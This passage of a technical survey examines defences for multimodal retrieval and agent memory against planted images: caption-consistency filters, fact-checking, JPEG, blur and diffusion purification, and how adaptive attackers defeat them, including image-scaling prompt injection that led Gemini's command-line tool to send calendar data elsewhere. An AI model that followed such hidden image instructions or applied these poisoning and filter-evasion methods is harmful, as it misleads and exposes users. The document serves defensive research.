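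Hidden marks may also help the owner of an image collection find out whether a company is using it without permission. AQUA, the method proposed in *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment* (Chen, Lou and Wang, 2025), marks a collection by adding synthetic pictures that contain invented facts. One shows the made-up acronym UGP with its full name, "Unicorn Grammar Parser". Others show unlikely scenes, such as a dog reading a book with an apple on its head. The owner then asks the suspected service what UGP stands for, or which fruit is on the dog's head. If the service gives the planted answers significantly more often than a system without the pictures, it has probably copied the collection.

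AQUA traces an answer back to a collection but does not check whether a picture is true. It depends on the service not checking either, because the service has to retrieve an invented picture and repeat what it shows, which is also how poisoning works. A service that learned to reject false pictures would therefore also make the owner's marks harder to detect. Chen and colleagues designed the pictures to escape filtering and to survive image transformations.

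Signatures are likely to work best in collections where one organisation controls the sources. C2PA lets whoever runs a validator add their own trusted authorities and keep a private list of trusted individual signers. A hospital could give its scanners signing keys and send any scan without a recognised signature to a person for review. An attacker using the medical attack M3Att could then add a new scan only by compromising a scanner or key, or if a reviewer made a mistake. But M3Att puts its false claims in the written report, so the hospital would have to sign the scan and report together. C2PA's format can cover a collection of files with one manifest, which would reveal if someone later replaced the report. The signature would still be valid if a doctor had made an honest mistake in the report.

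## Checking an image against its text

When a hospital signs a scan and its report together, the signature shows that nobody has changed either one since, but not that the report describes what is in the scan. A system can check that itself, because most stored images come with text to compare them with: a caption, the conversation in which the user sent the picture, or published facts about the subject. If the user wrote about noodles and the model sees a bowl of fruit, the photo, the text or the model is wrong.

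This kind of check doesn't require a camera that signs its images, and it works on pictures already in storage. But it only measures whether the image and text agree, so a false picture with a matching false caption can pass.

### What a system can compare

The cheapest version reuses the image encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ and text encoder $\mathcal{E}_t$ from shared-embedding retrieval. The system flags image $I$ with caption $c$ if their similarity falls below a cut-off $\tau$:

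$$\cos\big(\mathcal{E}_v(I),\, \mathcal{E}_t(c)\big) < \tau$$

People who assemble large sets of image-text pairs already use this test to discard bad matches, as Ha and colleagues point out.

Other versions turn the picture into words first. A vision model writes a fresh caption, and the system compares it with the stored text. A language model can also judge whether the caption is believable, or look for outside sources that confirm it. MirrorCheck, a 2024 method for detecting perturbed images, captions the picture, has an image generator draw a new picture from the caption, and compares the two pictures. If the captioning model describes the noodle photo as fruit, the new picture will show fruit and should differ clearly from the original.

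| Check | What the system compares | Added work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | Image and stored text | Two embeddings, which the system may already have |
| Fresh caption | New caption and stored text | One captioning call and a text comparison |
| Language model as judge | Caption and what the model finds plausible | One captioning call and one judging call |
| Fact-check | Caption and outside sources | One captioning call, at least one checking call and web searches |
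| Regenerated image | Stored image and a picture drawn from its caption | One captioning call, one image generation and two embeddings |

The three studies that tried such checks on planted images report no running times, so the number of model calls is the best available guide to delay. A similarity threshold should add very little delay, while a fact-check has to wait for web searches. All five checks can run at upload, where a delay doesn't hold up an answer. For comparison, the image reconstruction in Qian's defence, which also runs a generative model, took 0.3 seconds per upload.

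### How the cut-off trades attacks against lost images

Suppose a memory holds ten genuine photos and five false entries. The genuine photos have invented caption-similarity scores of 0.34, 0.33, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18. The noodle photo scores lowest because the user's caption, "Lunch at the new place near the office", doesn't describe any food.

| False entry | Similarity |
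|---|---|
| A photo of a pizza, stored as "noodles with peanuts" | 0.12 |
| A noodle photo perturbed to look like fruit to models, stored as "noodles with peanuts" | 0.16 |
| A true noodle photo, stored as "noodles, no nuts" | 0.28 |
| A noodle photo with the peanuts erased, stored as "a bowl of noodles" | 0.30 |
| A generated picture of plain noodles, with a caption written to match | 0.35 |

The system flags everything below the cut-off:

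| Cut-off | False entries caught | Genuine photos lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.20 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.29 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.32 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.36 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

A low cut-off rejects the crude mismatches with little loss of genuine photos. A cut-off high enough to reject the third false entry also rejects half of the genuine photos. The fifth false entry scores higher than any genuine photo, so the only cut-off that rejects it rejects everything. As the cut-off rises, the first genuine photo lost is the one that the allergy question depends on. Users often write captions that say where or why they took a picture, and a similarity test gives lower scores to such captions even though nothing is wrong with them.

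### Pairs made to agree

Ha and colleagues ran this test against their own attacks. They set the cut-off to flag 5% of more than 50,000 genuine pairs. The test flagged none of the planted pairs from their four attacks.

This is worse than chance, since flagging 5% of entries at random would have caught about six of the 125 pairs that each localized attack planted. The planted pictures must have matched their captions better than many genuine ones did, which is understandable because an image generator had drawn each to fit its caption. The globalized attack's pictures show nothing recognisable, but the attacker computed them to lie close to text in the embedding space, and Ha and colleagues say this also gave them a high similarity to their captions. In a collection of 10,000 genuine photos, this check would remove about 500 and leave every planted pair in place.

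The second audit flagged an entry if its text was unusually hard for a language model to predict, or if simplifying the image revealed signs of a perturbation. Its false positive rate was also 5%.

| Attack | Planted entries detected |
|---|---|
| Localized, without access to the system | 10.4% |
| Localized, tuned to the retriever | 7.2% |
| Globalized, tuned to the retriever | 3.2% |
| Globalized, with full access | 4.0% |

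Only the first result is clearly above the 5% rate at which genuine entries are flagged. If 100 of 10,000 entries were planted by that attack, a reviewer would have to check about 495 flagged genuine entries to find 10 false ones. The last two rows are hard to interpret because the globalized attacks plant only five pairs or one pair for the whole question set, and 4.0% of one pair is impossible.

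An attacker can also use the check while preparing the attack. Edemacu and Shokri, who left the images alone and changed only the text, wrote it into the problem their attacker solves. For a question $q$ and an image $I$, the attacker looks for a text $t$ that satisfies

$$\max_t \; \mathrm{sim}(q, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(I, t) \ge \tau$$

The defender's cut-off has become the attacker's constraint. Any false text that fails it never enters the collection.

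Edemacu and Shokri then compared how well the true and the false captions matched the same images, using four different encoders. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily for every encoder. The paper gives no detection rate, but if true and false captions have nearly the same distribution of scores, a cut-off that flags 5% of the true ones will catch only about 5% of the false ones. The overlap on all four encoders also suggests that switching encoders wouldn't help much.

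A similarity threshold is probably better at catching careless attacks and honest mistakes, such as a photo filed under the wrong name, but neither study tested it on such pairs.

### Caption filters in an agent's memory

Bouzidi and colleagues tested three text-based filters against LUCID, their attack that uses perturbed photos. They tested only its injection mode, in which the photo is on a new topic, and used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers.

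- The caption judge is a language model that reads the caption of a new photo before the system stores it, and rejects the caption if it seems false.
- The drift filter compares the wording of the new caption with other text, using a score that gives more weight to rare words, and rejects the caption if the score is below 0.20.
- The similarity filter works at retrieval and drops any fetched entry whose similarity score is below 0.10.

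These are the attack success rates with each filter:

| Filter | AUGUSTUS | MuRAG | NGMemory | UniversalRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Caption judge | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Drift filter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| Similarity filter | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

As in the main injection tests, the rates are consistent with only 16 questions per system, so a 6.3-point change corresponds to one question.

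The judge had no effect because it had no knowledge of the photo apart from the caption, and "a bowl of sliced fresh fruit" is a plausible thing to photograph. If a vision model misreads the altered photo and then writes the caption, the caption will contain the same mistake. A system that compares an image with a caption it wrote itself has the same problem, since it is comparing the model's reading of the image with itself.

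The drift filter rejected 17 of 20 planted captions, yet three of the four memory systems were no safer. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that those systems could find the entry from the text of the turn, without the caption. The filter had removed the caption but left the altered photo in memory, where the generator could still read it. Such a filter should hold back the whole entry, including the picture.

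The attacks still succeeded without most of the captions, but this doesn't prove that the altered pixels alone caused the damage, because these tests also lack a comparison with unaltered photos.

On UniversalRAG, retrieval of the planted entries fell from 93.8% to 18.8%, and the attack success rate also ended at 18.8%. Three captions passed the filter and three attacks succeeded, so the successes may all come from entries the filter missed.

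It is unclear how many genuine captions the drift filter rejected, but there is reason to expect a high number. The basic injection message is a neutral request to describe a photo, and it shares almost no words with any accurate caption. If the filter compares captions with that message, accurate ones would fail too. The filter didn't reduce the quality of answers to ordinary questions on NGMemory (F1 was 0.555 with the filter and 0.545 without it), but F1 doesn't directly count lost captions.

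The similarity filter tests for relevance, which is a poor way to detect a planted photo because the photo is meant to match the user's question. A low score is more likely to belong to a genuine entry that is worded differently. On NGMemory, the filter reduced the number of successful attacks by one and lowered the F1 score from 0.545 to 0.453.

The paper's prose and its table disagree about some of these results:

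| Result | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter, attack success | Unchanged at 31.2% | Unchanged on two systems, but down from 37.5% on NGMemory and from 43.8% on UniversalRAG |
| Drift filter on the graph-based systems | Unaffected | Attack success no lower, but retrieval on NGMemory down from 100% to 68.8% |
| Drift filter on UniversalRAG | Neutralised the attack | 18.8% of attacks still succeeded |

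The table gives the similarity filter slightly more credit than the prose does, though the difference amounts to three questions across four systems.

### Photos with nothing to contradict them

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that injection is inherently harder to detect than LUCID's other mode, poisoning, which alters a photo that the conversation already describes. In their example of poisoning, a user asks what breed his dog Milo is, and the assistant answers that Milo looks like a cocker spaniel. Models then identify the dog in the altered photo as a Brittany spaniel. The entry's text now conflicts with its picture, which a check could detect.

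Text-only checks may be able to detect this conflict, although the paper describes it as invisible to them. In the paper's own example, the altered entry has a caption that names the Brittany spaniel next to a reply that names the cocker spaniel, so a language model could notice the difference without seeing the photo.

With injection, the user's message fits any picture. "Here's a photo from my recent activities" could accompany a photo of noodles or of fruit. "Lunch at the new place near the office" is almost as uninformative, since people eat fruit for lunch too. Similarly, if a caption never mentioned peanuts, comparing it with the photo can't show that someone has edited them out.

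The three filters were therefore tested on injection, where, by the paper's own argument, the surrounding text is least useful. Nobody tested them on poisoning, where comparing an image with the conversation has the best chance of working. The paper's conclusion still recommends checking that images and text are consistent, which is reasonable for poisoning but would do little against injection.

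Bouzidi and colleagues also considered comparing each entry with an earlier copy of itself. They report that entries kept about 90% of their words after poisoning, and conclude that such a comparison would struggle to find the altered ones. But this figure seems to be an average over the whole memory, of which only about 15% was poisoned, because the same measure was exactly 100% for injection, which leaves old entries unchanged. If so, the poisoned entries kept only about 35% of their words, and the change would be easy to see. The comparison still requires a copy from before the attack, which doesn't exist if the photo was altered before upload.

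The user may provide a better check. In the injection tests, the assistant's reply to the new photo was empty, but a real assistant would normally answer immediately. A user who has just photographed a bowl of noodles would probably notice that a reply about fresh fruit is wrong. If the user doesn't correct it, the reply is also stored in memory, and the stored conversation then agrees with the false reading. When a user uploads an important photo, the assistant could say what it sees and ask for confirmation while the user still remembers the meal. The user would be less likely to notice an omission, such as a description of the noodles that leaves out the peanuts.

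### Fact-checking the caption

Photos of public subjects can be compared with published facts, even if the user wrote nothing about them. Liang and colleagues tried this on 180 of their edited pictures. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each one, GPT-5 screened the caption for instructions aimed at the model, and Qwen3.6-Plus checked its claims on the web. Each picture therefore needed at least three model calls plus the web searches.

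The combined check blocked 41 of 180 captions (22.78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 29%). It did much better than the forensic detector, which blocked 3.89% of the same number of pictures, but it still passed more than three quarters of the false pictures.

The main reason is that the prompt called for a concise summary to help retrieval, and such a summary often left out the false detail, as with the rooster's toes. The fact-checker then confirmed that the remaining statements were accurate. The same check blocked attacks with false text much more often, because the false claim in those attacks is written out.

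As with the forensic detector, Liang and colleagues didn't report how many of the true originals the check would have blocked. The captions of the true and edited pictures were nearly the same in most pairs, so if the fact-checker rejected some captions over details the edit didn't change, it would reject the originals too. Part of the 22.78% may therefore be false alarms unrelated to the edits.

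Fact-checking also has little to offer for private photos. No website records what was on the user's noodles that day.

### Second opinions and closer questions

One objection is that these tests used weak versions of the check. A stronger version could use a captioning model independent of the rest of the system, or ask about the specific detail that matters. Existing evidence supports each suggestion for some kinds of false image and not for others.

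An independent model should help most with perturbed images, since the attacker computes the pattern to mislead particular models. If one captioning model labels a photo as noodles and another labels it as fruit, that is a good reason to hold the photo back. In tests by Shereen and colleagues, a page prepared to get past one judging model mostly failed with another. But LUCID succeeded with the unfamiliar encoder GME, although the text in the planted entries may account for some of that success.

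MirrorCheck depends on the same kind of independence. If the captioning model misreads the noodle photo as fruit, the image generator draws a bowl of fruit, and an image encoder then compares the drawing with the stored photo. An encoder that isn't misled will detect the mismatch. But LUCID moves the photo's embedding toward that of a fruit picture, so an encoder that the attack also misleads would find a good match, and the photo would pass.

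Using independent models doesn't help with edited images, because the images really do show the false detail. Liang and colleagues tested six generators from several companies, and the edited images misled them all about equally often. MirrorCheck would also pass edited images, since an image generated from an accurate caption of an edited photo should look much like that photo.

For edited images, asking about the detail directly is more promising. The six generators' answers show that models can usually read such a detail when a question points to it. A system could ask "What is on top of the noodles?" and check the answer instead of the caption. Edemacu and Shokri suggest a similar check for false text as future work, in which a model matches each part of a description to a region of the image. This could catch a contradiction that an overall similarity score misses, such as a photo of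 peanuts stored with the text "no nuts".

A closer question produces a clear claim, but the system still needs something to compare it with. It could use the model's parametric knowledge by asking the question with and without the picture, and flagging the picture if the answer changes. By a rough estimate from Liang and colleagues' averages, the check would flag at least 31% of the false pictures, since 49.3% of answers were correct without a picture and false pictures overrode 62.4% of those. But it would also flag at least 34% of the true pictures, the ones that made retrieval worthwhile by correcting a wrong answer.

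Asking detailed questions about a photo also takes more computation than captioning it. A system can caption a photo once at upload, but the details that matter depend on the user's question, so it has to inspect the photo again for each new question while the user waits. With ten retrieved photos, that means up to ten extra model calls per question, although they can run in parallel.

The inspection would cover the part of the picture relevant to the nephew's question. But if someone had erased the peanuts, the model would correctly report no peanuts in the picture, and nothing in the user's caption or the model's training would contradict that report. The system would need a separate record of the meal, such as the restaurant's menu, and a way to decide whether to trust that record or the picture.

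## Re-encoding images before they are read

Re-encoding rewrites an image's pixels before any model reads them. It relies on the visible content surviving the rewrite better than an attacker's hidden pattern does. The system can do this to every image without a signature, caption or second record of the meal. Re-encoding doesn't test whether a picture is genuine and can't restore peanuts erased from a photo, but it may help with the perturbed version of the noodle photo, which models read as fruit.

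### How JPEG discards fine detail

JPEG, the usual format for photos, makes files smaller by dropping detail that people barely notice. The software works in five steps:

1. It converts each pixel's three colour values into one value for brightness and two for colour, and usually stores the colour at half the resolution.
2. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It turns each block into 64 numbers called coefficients, using the discrete cosine transform. Each coefficient measures how strongly one wave pattern is present, from the block's average brightness to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels.
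4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, and a lower quality setting makes them all larger.
5. It stores the whole numbers. To display the picture, a program multiplies them by the step sizes and reverses the transform.

Most of the loss comes from the rounding. If $c$ is a coefficient and $Q$ its step size, the displayed picture contains

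$$\hat{c} = Q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/Q)$$

Suppose the step size is 20:

| Coefficient | Divided by 20 | Rounded | After decoding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43, the true value | 2.15 | 2 | 40 | Slightly changed |
| 49, after an attacker adds 6 | 2.45 | 2 | 40 | The attacker's change disappears |
| 51, after an attacker adds 8 | 2.55 | 3 | 60 | The change grows from 8 to 20 |
| 7, a faint genuine detail | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | The detail disappears |

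Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, express this as a condition. A change $d$ disappears if

$$|d| < \frac{Q}{2} - |r|, \qquad r = c - Q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/Q)$$

In the example, $r$ is 3, so any change smaller than 7 disappears. At a high quality setting with a step of 4, the limit would be 1, and most of the attacker's change would remain.

Lin and colleagues used the condition to predict how much of a perturbation JPEG would cancel, and compared the prediction with whether a model then answered correctly. The correlation was 0.19 for one set of images and 0.26 for another, so exact cancellation explains only part of the protection. JPEG can also weaken a perturbation by scrambling it. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), a study of images altered to disrupt the training of image generators, found that compressing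 50 such images at quality 25 replaced the computed pattern of changes with what looked like random error, and random changes do much less harm than computed ones.

### Blurring and shrinking

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If a soft-edged spot has a spread of $s$ pixels and the blur a spread of $\sigma$, the centre of the spot keeps this share of its contrast:

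$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 4$, a spot with a spread of 1 pixel keeps 6% of its contrast, one with a spread of 4 keeps 50%, and one with a spread of 12 keeps 90%. A pattern that changes from pixel to pixel therefore fades, while the outline of the bowl stays. But a crumb of peanut in a small image may be as fine as the attacker's pattern, in which case it fades just as much. The same blur removes far less from a large phone photo, so a setting that works at one image size may not work at another.

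Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels and has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues tested shrinking and compression together on a simulated shop page, where an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B had to pick the requested product from five photos. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product. The budget was 64/255, four times LUCID's. Changes that large are visible, but human annotators could still recognise the products. The researchers then halved the altered photo's size, compressed it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged it again.

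Smooth perturbations that weren't designed to survive re-encoding misled the agent on 41 of 60 pages before re-encoding and on 2 after. Perturbations designed to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur misled the agent on 37 pages before and 31 after. How effective re-encoding appears in a test therefore depends heavily on which attack the defender chooses.

### Purification by a diffusion model

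A defender can also clean an existing picture $x$ with a diffusion model. The system first mixes in fresh random noise $\eta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \eta$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 to 1. As it rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the picture fades and noise replaces it. The diffusion model then removes the noise, producing a picture that resembles the natural images in its training data. With enough noise, little of the attacker's pattern remains for the model to reconstruct. The reconstruction step in Qian's CognitiveGuard works this way.

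Purification doesn't usually recover the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they mostly smooth a perturbation into something more uniform. The model also has to estimate any detail the noise has covered. If the noise covered the crushed peanuts, the cleaned photo may show a convincing bowl without them.

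The noise level therefore matters, as the quality setting does for JPEG. These are Lin and colleagues' results on the shop pages, using 200 clean pages and 60 attacked ones:

| Treatment | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Correct choices under attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 1.0 points | 28.3% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 6.0 points | 45.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 points | 68.3% |
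| Diffusion, noise level 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

Diffusion protected much better than JPEG compression for a similar loss of accuracy, up to a level of about 0.3. Raising the level to 0.4 more than doubled the loss without improving protection. The comparison somewhat favors diffusion, because some of the attacks in this test could survive JPEG compression and none were built to survive diffusion.

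Choosing the noise level separately for each picture didn't help. SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each picture needs, kept 56.7% of choices correct under attack, while a fixed level with the same loss on clean pages kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly rose on altered photos because its estimator didn't distinguish a smooth perturbation from ordinary content.

### LUCID after blur and compression

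Bouzidi and colleagues tested a Gaussian blur of radius 4 and JPEG compression at quality 25 against LUCID. As in their tests of text filters, they used only the injection mode, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The system re-encoded the altered photo and then wrote a new caption for it.

| Attack success | No defence | Blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | 31.2% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| MuRAG | 31.2% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
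| NGMemory | 37.5% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| UniversalRAG | 43.8% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Mean | 35.9% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

Both treatments did better than any of the text filters, which helped on at most two of the four systems. However, the sample is small. The percentages are again consistent with 16 questions per system, or 64 in total. On that count, 23 attacks succeeded without a defence (95% confidence interval 25% to 48%), 10 with blur (9% to 26%) and 12 with JPEG (11% to 30%). Blur and JPEG differ by two questions, so the test doesn't show which is better.

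Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 64 trials as independent when the four systems seem to have received the same planted photos. If a photo fails to mislead GPT-4o-mini on one system, it will probably fail on the others too, so the evidence is closer to 16 photos tested four times than to 64 separate photos. The drop on all four systems is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because one change in how the model reads a few photos would show up on all of them.

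Re-encoding didn't keep the photos out of the results. The retrieval rates correspond to 59 of 64 questions without a defence, 60 with blur and 58 with JPEG. If every success came from a retrieved photo, the model repeated the false claim for 39% of the retrieved photos without a defence, 17% with blur and 21% with JPEG. The improvement therefore came from how the models read the photos. The text of the turn may have been enough to get the photos retrieved, as it was when a filter removed their captions.

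Some of the gain may come from the new captions, because the planted turns started out with captions of the attacker's target picture. Testing an altered photo with a new caption, but without blurring or compression, would separate the effect of the caption from the effect of changing the image. The remaining successes are uncertain too, since a model may call a blurred dish safe only because it can't see the allergen.

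Other researchers have measured similar gains from JPEG compression when the attacker hasn't prepared for it. In *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defence for vision-language models, compression raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 51% on ImageNet-D, a set of pictures that are hard to recognise, and from 45% to 68% on VQA-v2, a set of questions about everyday photos.

### Small print and other losses

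Bouzidi and colleagues report that re-encoding has a negligible effect on F1 for ordinary questions, but their benchmark, Mem-Gallery, is a poor test of lost detail. Only 100 of its 346 questions are in the two categories about finding, counting or comparing images. The others concern topics such as dates, earlier statements and changes of opinion, and the conversation often contains the answer.

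Even the image questions can be easy to answer from a blurred picture. One asks which image shows artificial intelligence in education, and the answer is a robot in front of a class. Another asks how many photos show vehicles, and a blurred car is still recognisable. An assistant could do well on these questions and still be unable to find crushed peanuts on noodles.

Lin and colleagues ran several diffusion purifiers on the shop pages and on a harder test, TextVQA, a set of questions about words in photographs. They timed the purifiers on Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions that a model attends to most.

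| Purifier | Points lost on text in photos | Points lost on shop pages | Time per cleaned shop page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, input shrunk to 256 × 256 | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 s |
| Divide-and-Conquer, full size, 4 steps | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 s |
| Divide-and-Conquer, full size, 200 steps | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 s |
| SSNI, full size | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 s |
| DiffCAP, full size | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 s |

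Shrinking the input caused most of the damage. The diffusion model works on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and earlier systems reduced every picture to that size. Cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles instead preserves small letters. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking the pictures lowered the score by 58.8 points. DiffCAP, which adds noise only until the picture's embedding meets a stopping rule, caused no measurable loss on text but gave the shop agent little protection, with 30.0% of its choices correct under attack.

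The four-step version's loss of 4.0 points was achieved by cleaning each photo 20 times. Lin and colleagues had the model answer from every copy and took the most common answer. The copies differ slightly because the noise is random. With a single copy, the average loss was 10.8 points, about the same as the 200-step version's 11.4, which is also an average over single copies. The extra denoising steps therefore gained nothing, and a system that has the compute for only one copy should expect to lose about 11 points.

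JPEG compression also lowers performance on ordinary photos. Lin and colleagues found that scores on the shop pages fell by 5.5 points at quality 20 and 6.0 points at quality 30. They didn't test quality 25, the setting used against LUCID. On these pages, the model has to recognise a product in a small photo, which should be easier than reading an ingredient list.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) gives indirect evidence about blur as a defense. It put harmful instructions into images as visible text and measured how often models followed them. Going from moderate to heavy blur lowered the rate from 73.5% to 26.7% for a Mistral model, from 38.3% to 25.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 14.9% to 0.7% for a Claude model, probably because the models could no longer read the words. The same blur would make harmless text, such as the allergen column on a photographed menu, just as hard to read.

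On TextVQA, cleaning only the regions with text lowered accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole picture, and cleaning only the other regions barely lowered it. Sparing the important regions would therefore preserve most of the accuracy, but attackers benefit from those same regions. A perturbation confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 photos, while one that covered an equal area elsewhere succeeded on only 5% of 21 photos. For the allergy question, cleaning the background but not the top of the noodles would leave most of the danger.

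Charts and scanned documents also rely on thin strokes and small labels, so the TextVQA losses are the nearest guide to them, though the loss will vary with print size and scan quality. Medical images differ because the important detail may be a faint line or spot with no clear edge. *Medusa* (2025), a study of attacks on medical RAG, describes one learned compression method as preserving diagnostic features, but a hospital would need stronger assurance. It could have a model, and ideally a radiologist, read the same scans before and after re-encoding and count the findings that disappear.

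Keeping the original file limits the damage. If a system overwrites the noodle photo with a blurred copy, it permanently loses the visible detail of the peanuts and the link between the file and any signed credential. If it keeps both versions, it can ask the same question about each and withhold the photo when one answer is "noodles" and the other is "fruit". But the answers will also differ when re-encoding has merely blurred some small print.

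### Time per image

Compressing or blurring an image the size of a shop page should take an ordinary processor between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds. This is a rough estimate, not a measurement from these studies. Lin and colleagues call JPEG and similar methods "cheap transformations" but give times only for diffusion.

The total time for diffusion depends on the number of copies. The four-step purifier takes 1.41 seconds on an H100 to make each copy of a TextVQA photo. Making twenty copies one after another would take about 28 seconds, and the model would then have to answer 20 times. On the shop pages, Lin and colleagues used four copies, which take 4.2 seconds unless the system makes them in parallel.

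Cleaning each picture once at upload avoids this delay when a question arrives, but the system has to store the cleaned copies.

### Attackers who expect re-encoding

Researchers first tried JPEG compression as a defence in 2016 and 2017, on image classifiers. Early results looked good partly because rounding disrupts the attacker's calculation. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so a program trying to calculate which way to change each pixel gets no useful result.

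In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can work around re-encoding. Because a compressed photo looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can run the real compression to see the result but ignore it when calculating how to change the pixels. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages over many random versions. Many defences that had seemed strong failed against these methods.

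The shortcut works less well on diffusion. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that JPEG and blur leave a clean picture almost unchanged, whereas diffusion alters its structure. The attacker therefore has to calculate through the denoising model, which takes much more computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that this extra computation doesn't make a defence robust, and that defences often look stronger than they are until someone designs an attack for them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how robustness estimates for diffusion defences fell as testing improved, down to 16.8% in a test that controlled for their randomness. That figure is pessimistic, because a real attacker can't know which noise a system will draw, but it shows how much of the protection comes from randomness.

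Recent tests on vision-language models follow the same pattern. Lin and colleagues cite PRAC, an attack on online shopping agents that succeeded against Qwen3-VL in 93.3% of cases. Compressing the images as JPEGs at quality 75 reduced this to 21.6%, but an attacker who prepared for JPEG raised it to 53.3%. *DRIFT* (2026) found a smaller increase for an attack on a robot's control model, from 2% to 28.7% at JPEG quality 50, when the attacker took the compression into account.

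Lin and colleagues also attacked their own defences. In their shop test, the adaptive attacker calculated the perturbation through the defence:

| Defence | Correct choices, attacker unaware of the defence | Correct choices, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise alone | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
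| The same, with more noise outside the mask | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG lost most of its benefit, while diffusion kept more than half. The last version did best, though it lost 5.3 points on clean pages. These figures may overstate how well diffusion works, since a stronger attack could lower them. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, the fixed-level purifier fell another 15 points, while Divide-and-Conquer fell 2.5.

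An attacker doesn't have to know the exact JPEG quality setting a system uses. On TextVQA photos with a perturbation budget of 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against perturbations prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% after the researchers added a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10. Websites and messaging apps compress most pictures, so an attacker who posts an image online has reason to prepare for compression even if the target system doesn't compress images itself.

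Preparing for compression may help less when the attacker doesn't know the target model. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested FOA-Attack, the method that LUCID extends, on four models. FOA-Attack succeeded in about 40% of cases after JPEG and 36% after blur. For a related method, M-Attack, preparing the images for random transformations made no difference to the averages, which stayed at 38% and 35%. The main difficulty in that test may have been misleading an unfamiliar model, with compression adding little.

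The rates of 15.6% and 18.8% are for LUCID images that were not built to survive blur or compression. Bouzidi and colleagues acknowledge that newer attacks may survive both treatments. Nobody knows how much of its lost success LUCID would regain if its images were built to survive them, and the results above suggest anything from none to most of it.

### Instructions that appear when an image shrinks

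Resizing can also put false content into a picture. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated images that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions once shrunk. Many AI products automatically shrink large uploads before passing them to the model.

The effect is possible because a program that shrinks an image calculates each new pixel from a few of the old ones and gives some more weight than others. An attacker can adjust the most heavily weighted pixels to control the small picture without making the large one look suspicious. Fine stripes on a shirt can show odd bands on a video call for a similar reason.

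Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent product. In the command-line case, the hidden text led the assistant to send the user's calendar data to another address. The user was not asked to confirm this because the tool's connection to outside services approved every action automatically. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model worked from the small one.

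A memory system has the same weakness if it stores the original image and shrinks it at each retrieval. A user who opens the stored photo to investigate a strange answer will find an ordinary picture. A fact-check of the caption or a person's review at upload will also miss the problem if it examines only the full-size file.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a system has to shrink pictures, it should show the user exactly what the model receives. The company advises against searching for a safer shrinking method, since attackers can adapt to each one. It also says text inside an image should trigger a sensitive action only if the user confirms it. A practical way to apply this advice to stored images is to shrink each picture once at upload, run every check on the small copy, and give the model that same copy later.

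### Why a visible edit survives

Re-encoding should do almost nothing against an edited image. Compression and mild blur preserve what a person can see, including the false details. After JPEG compression, the downspouts on the pub in Liang and colleagues' test set would still be black instead of red. A diffusion model should not correct them either, because a pub with black downspouts looks as natural as one with red ones.

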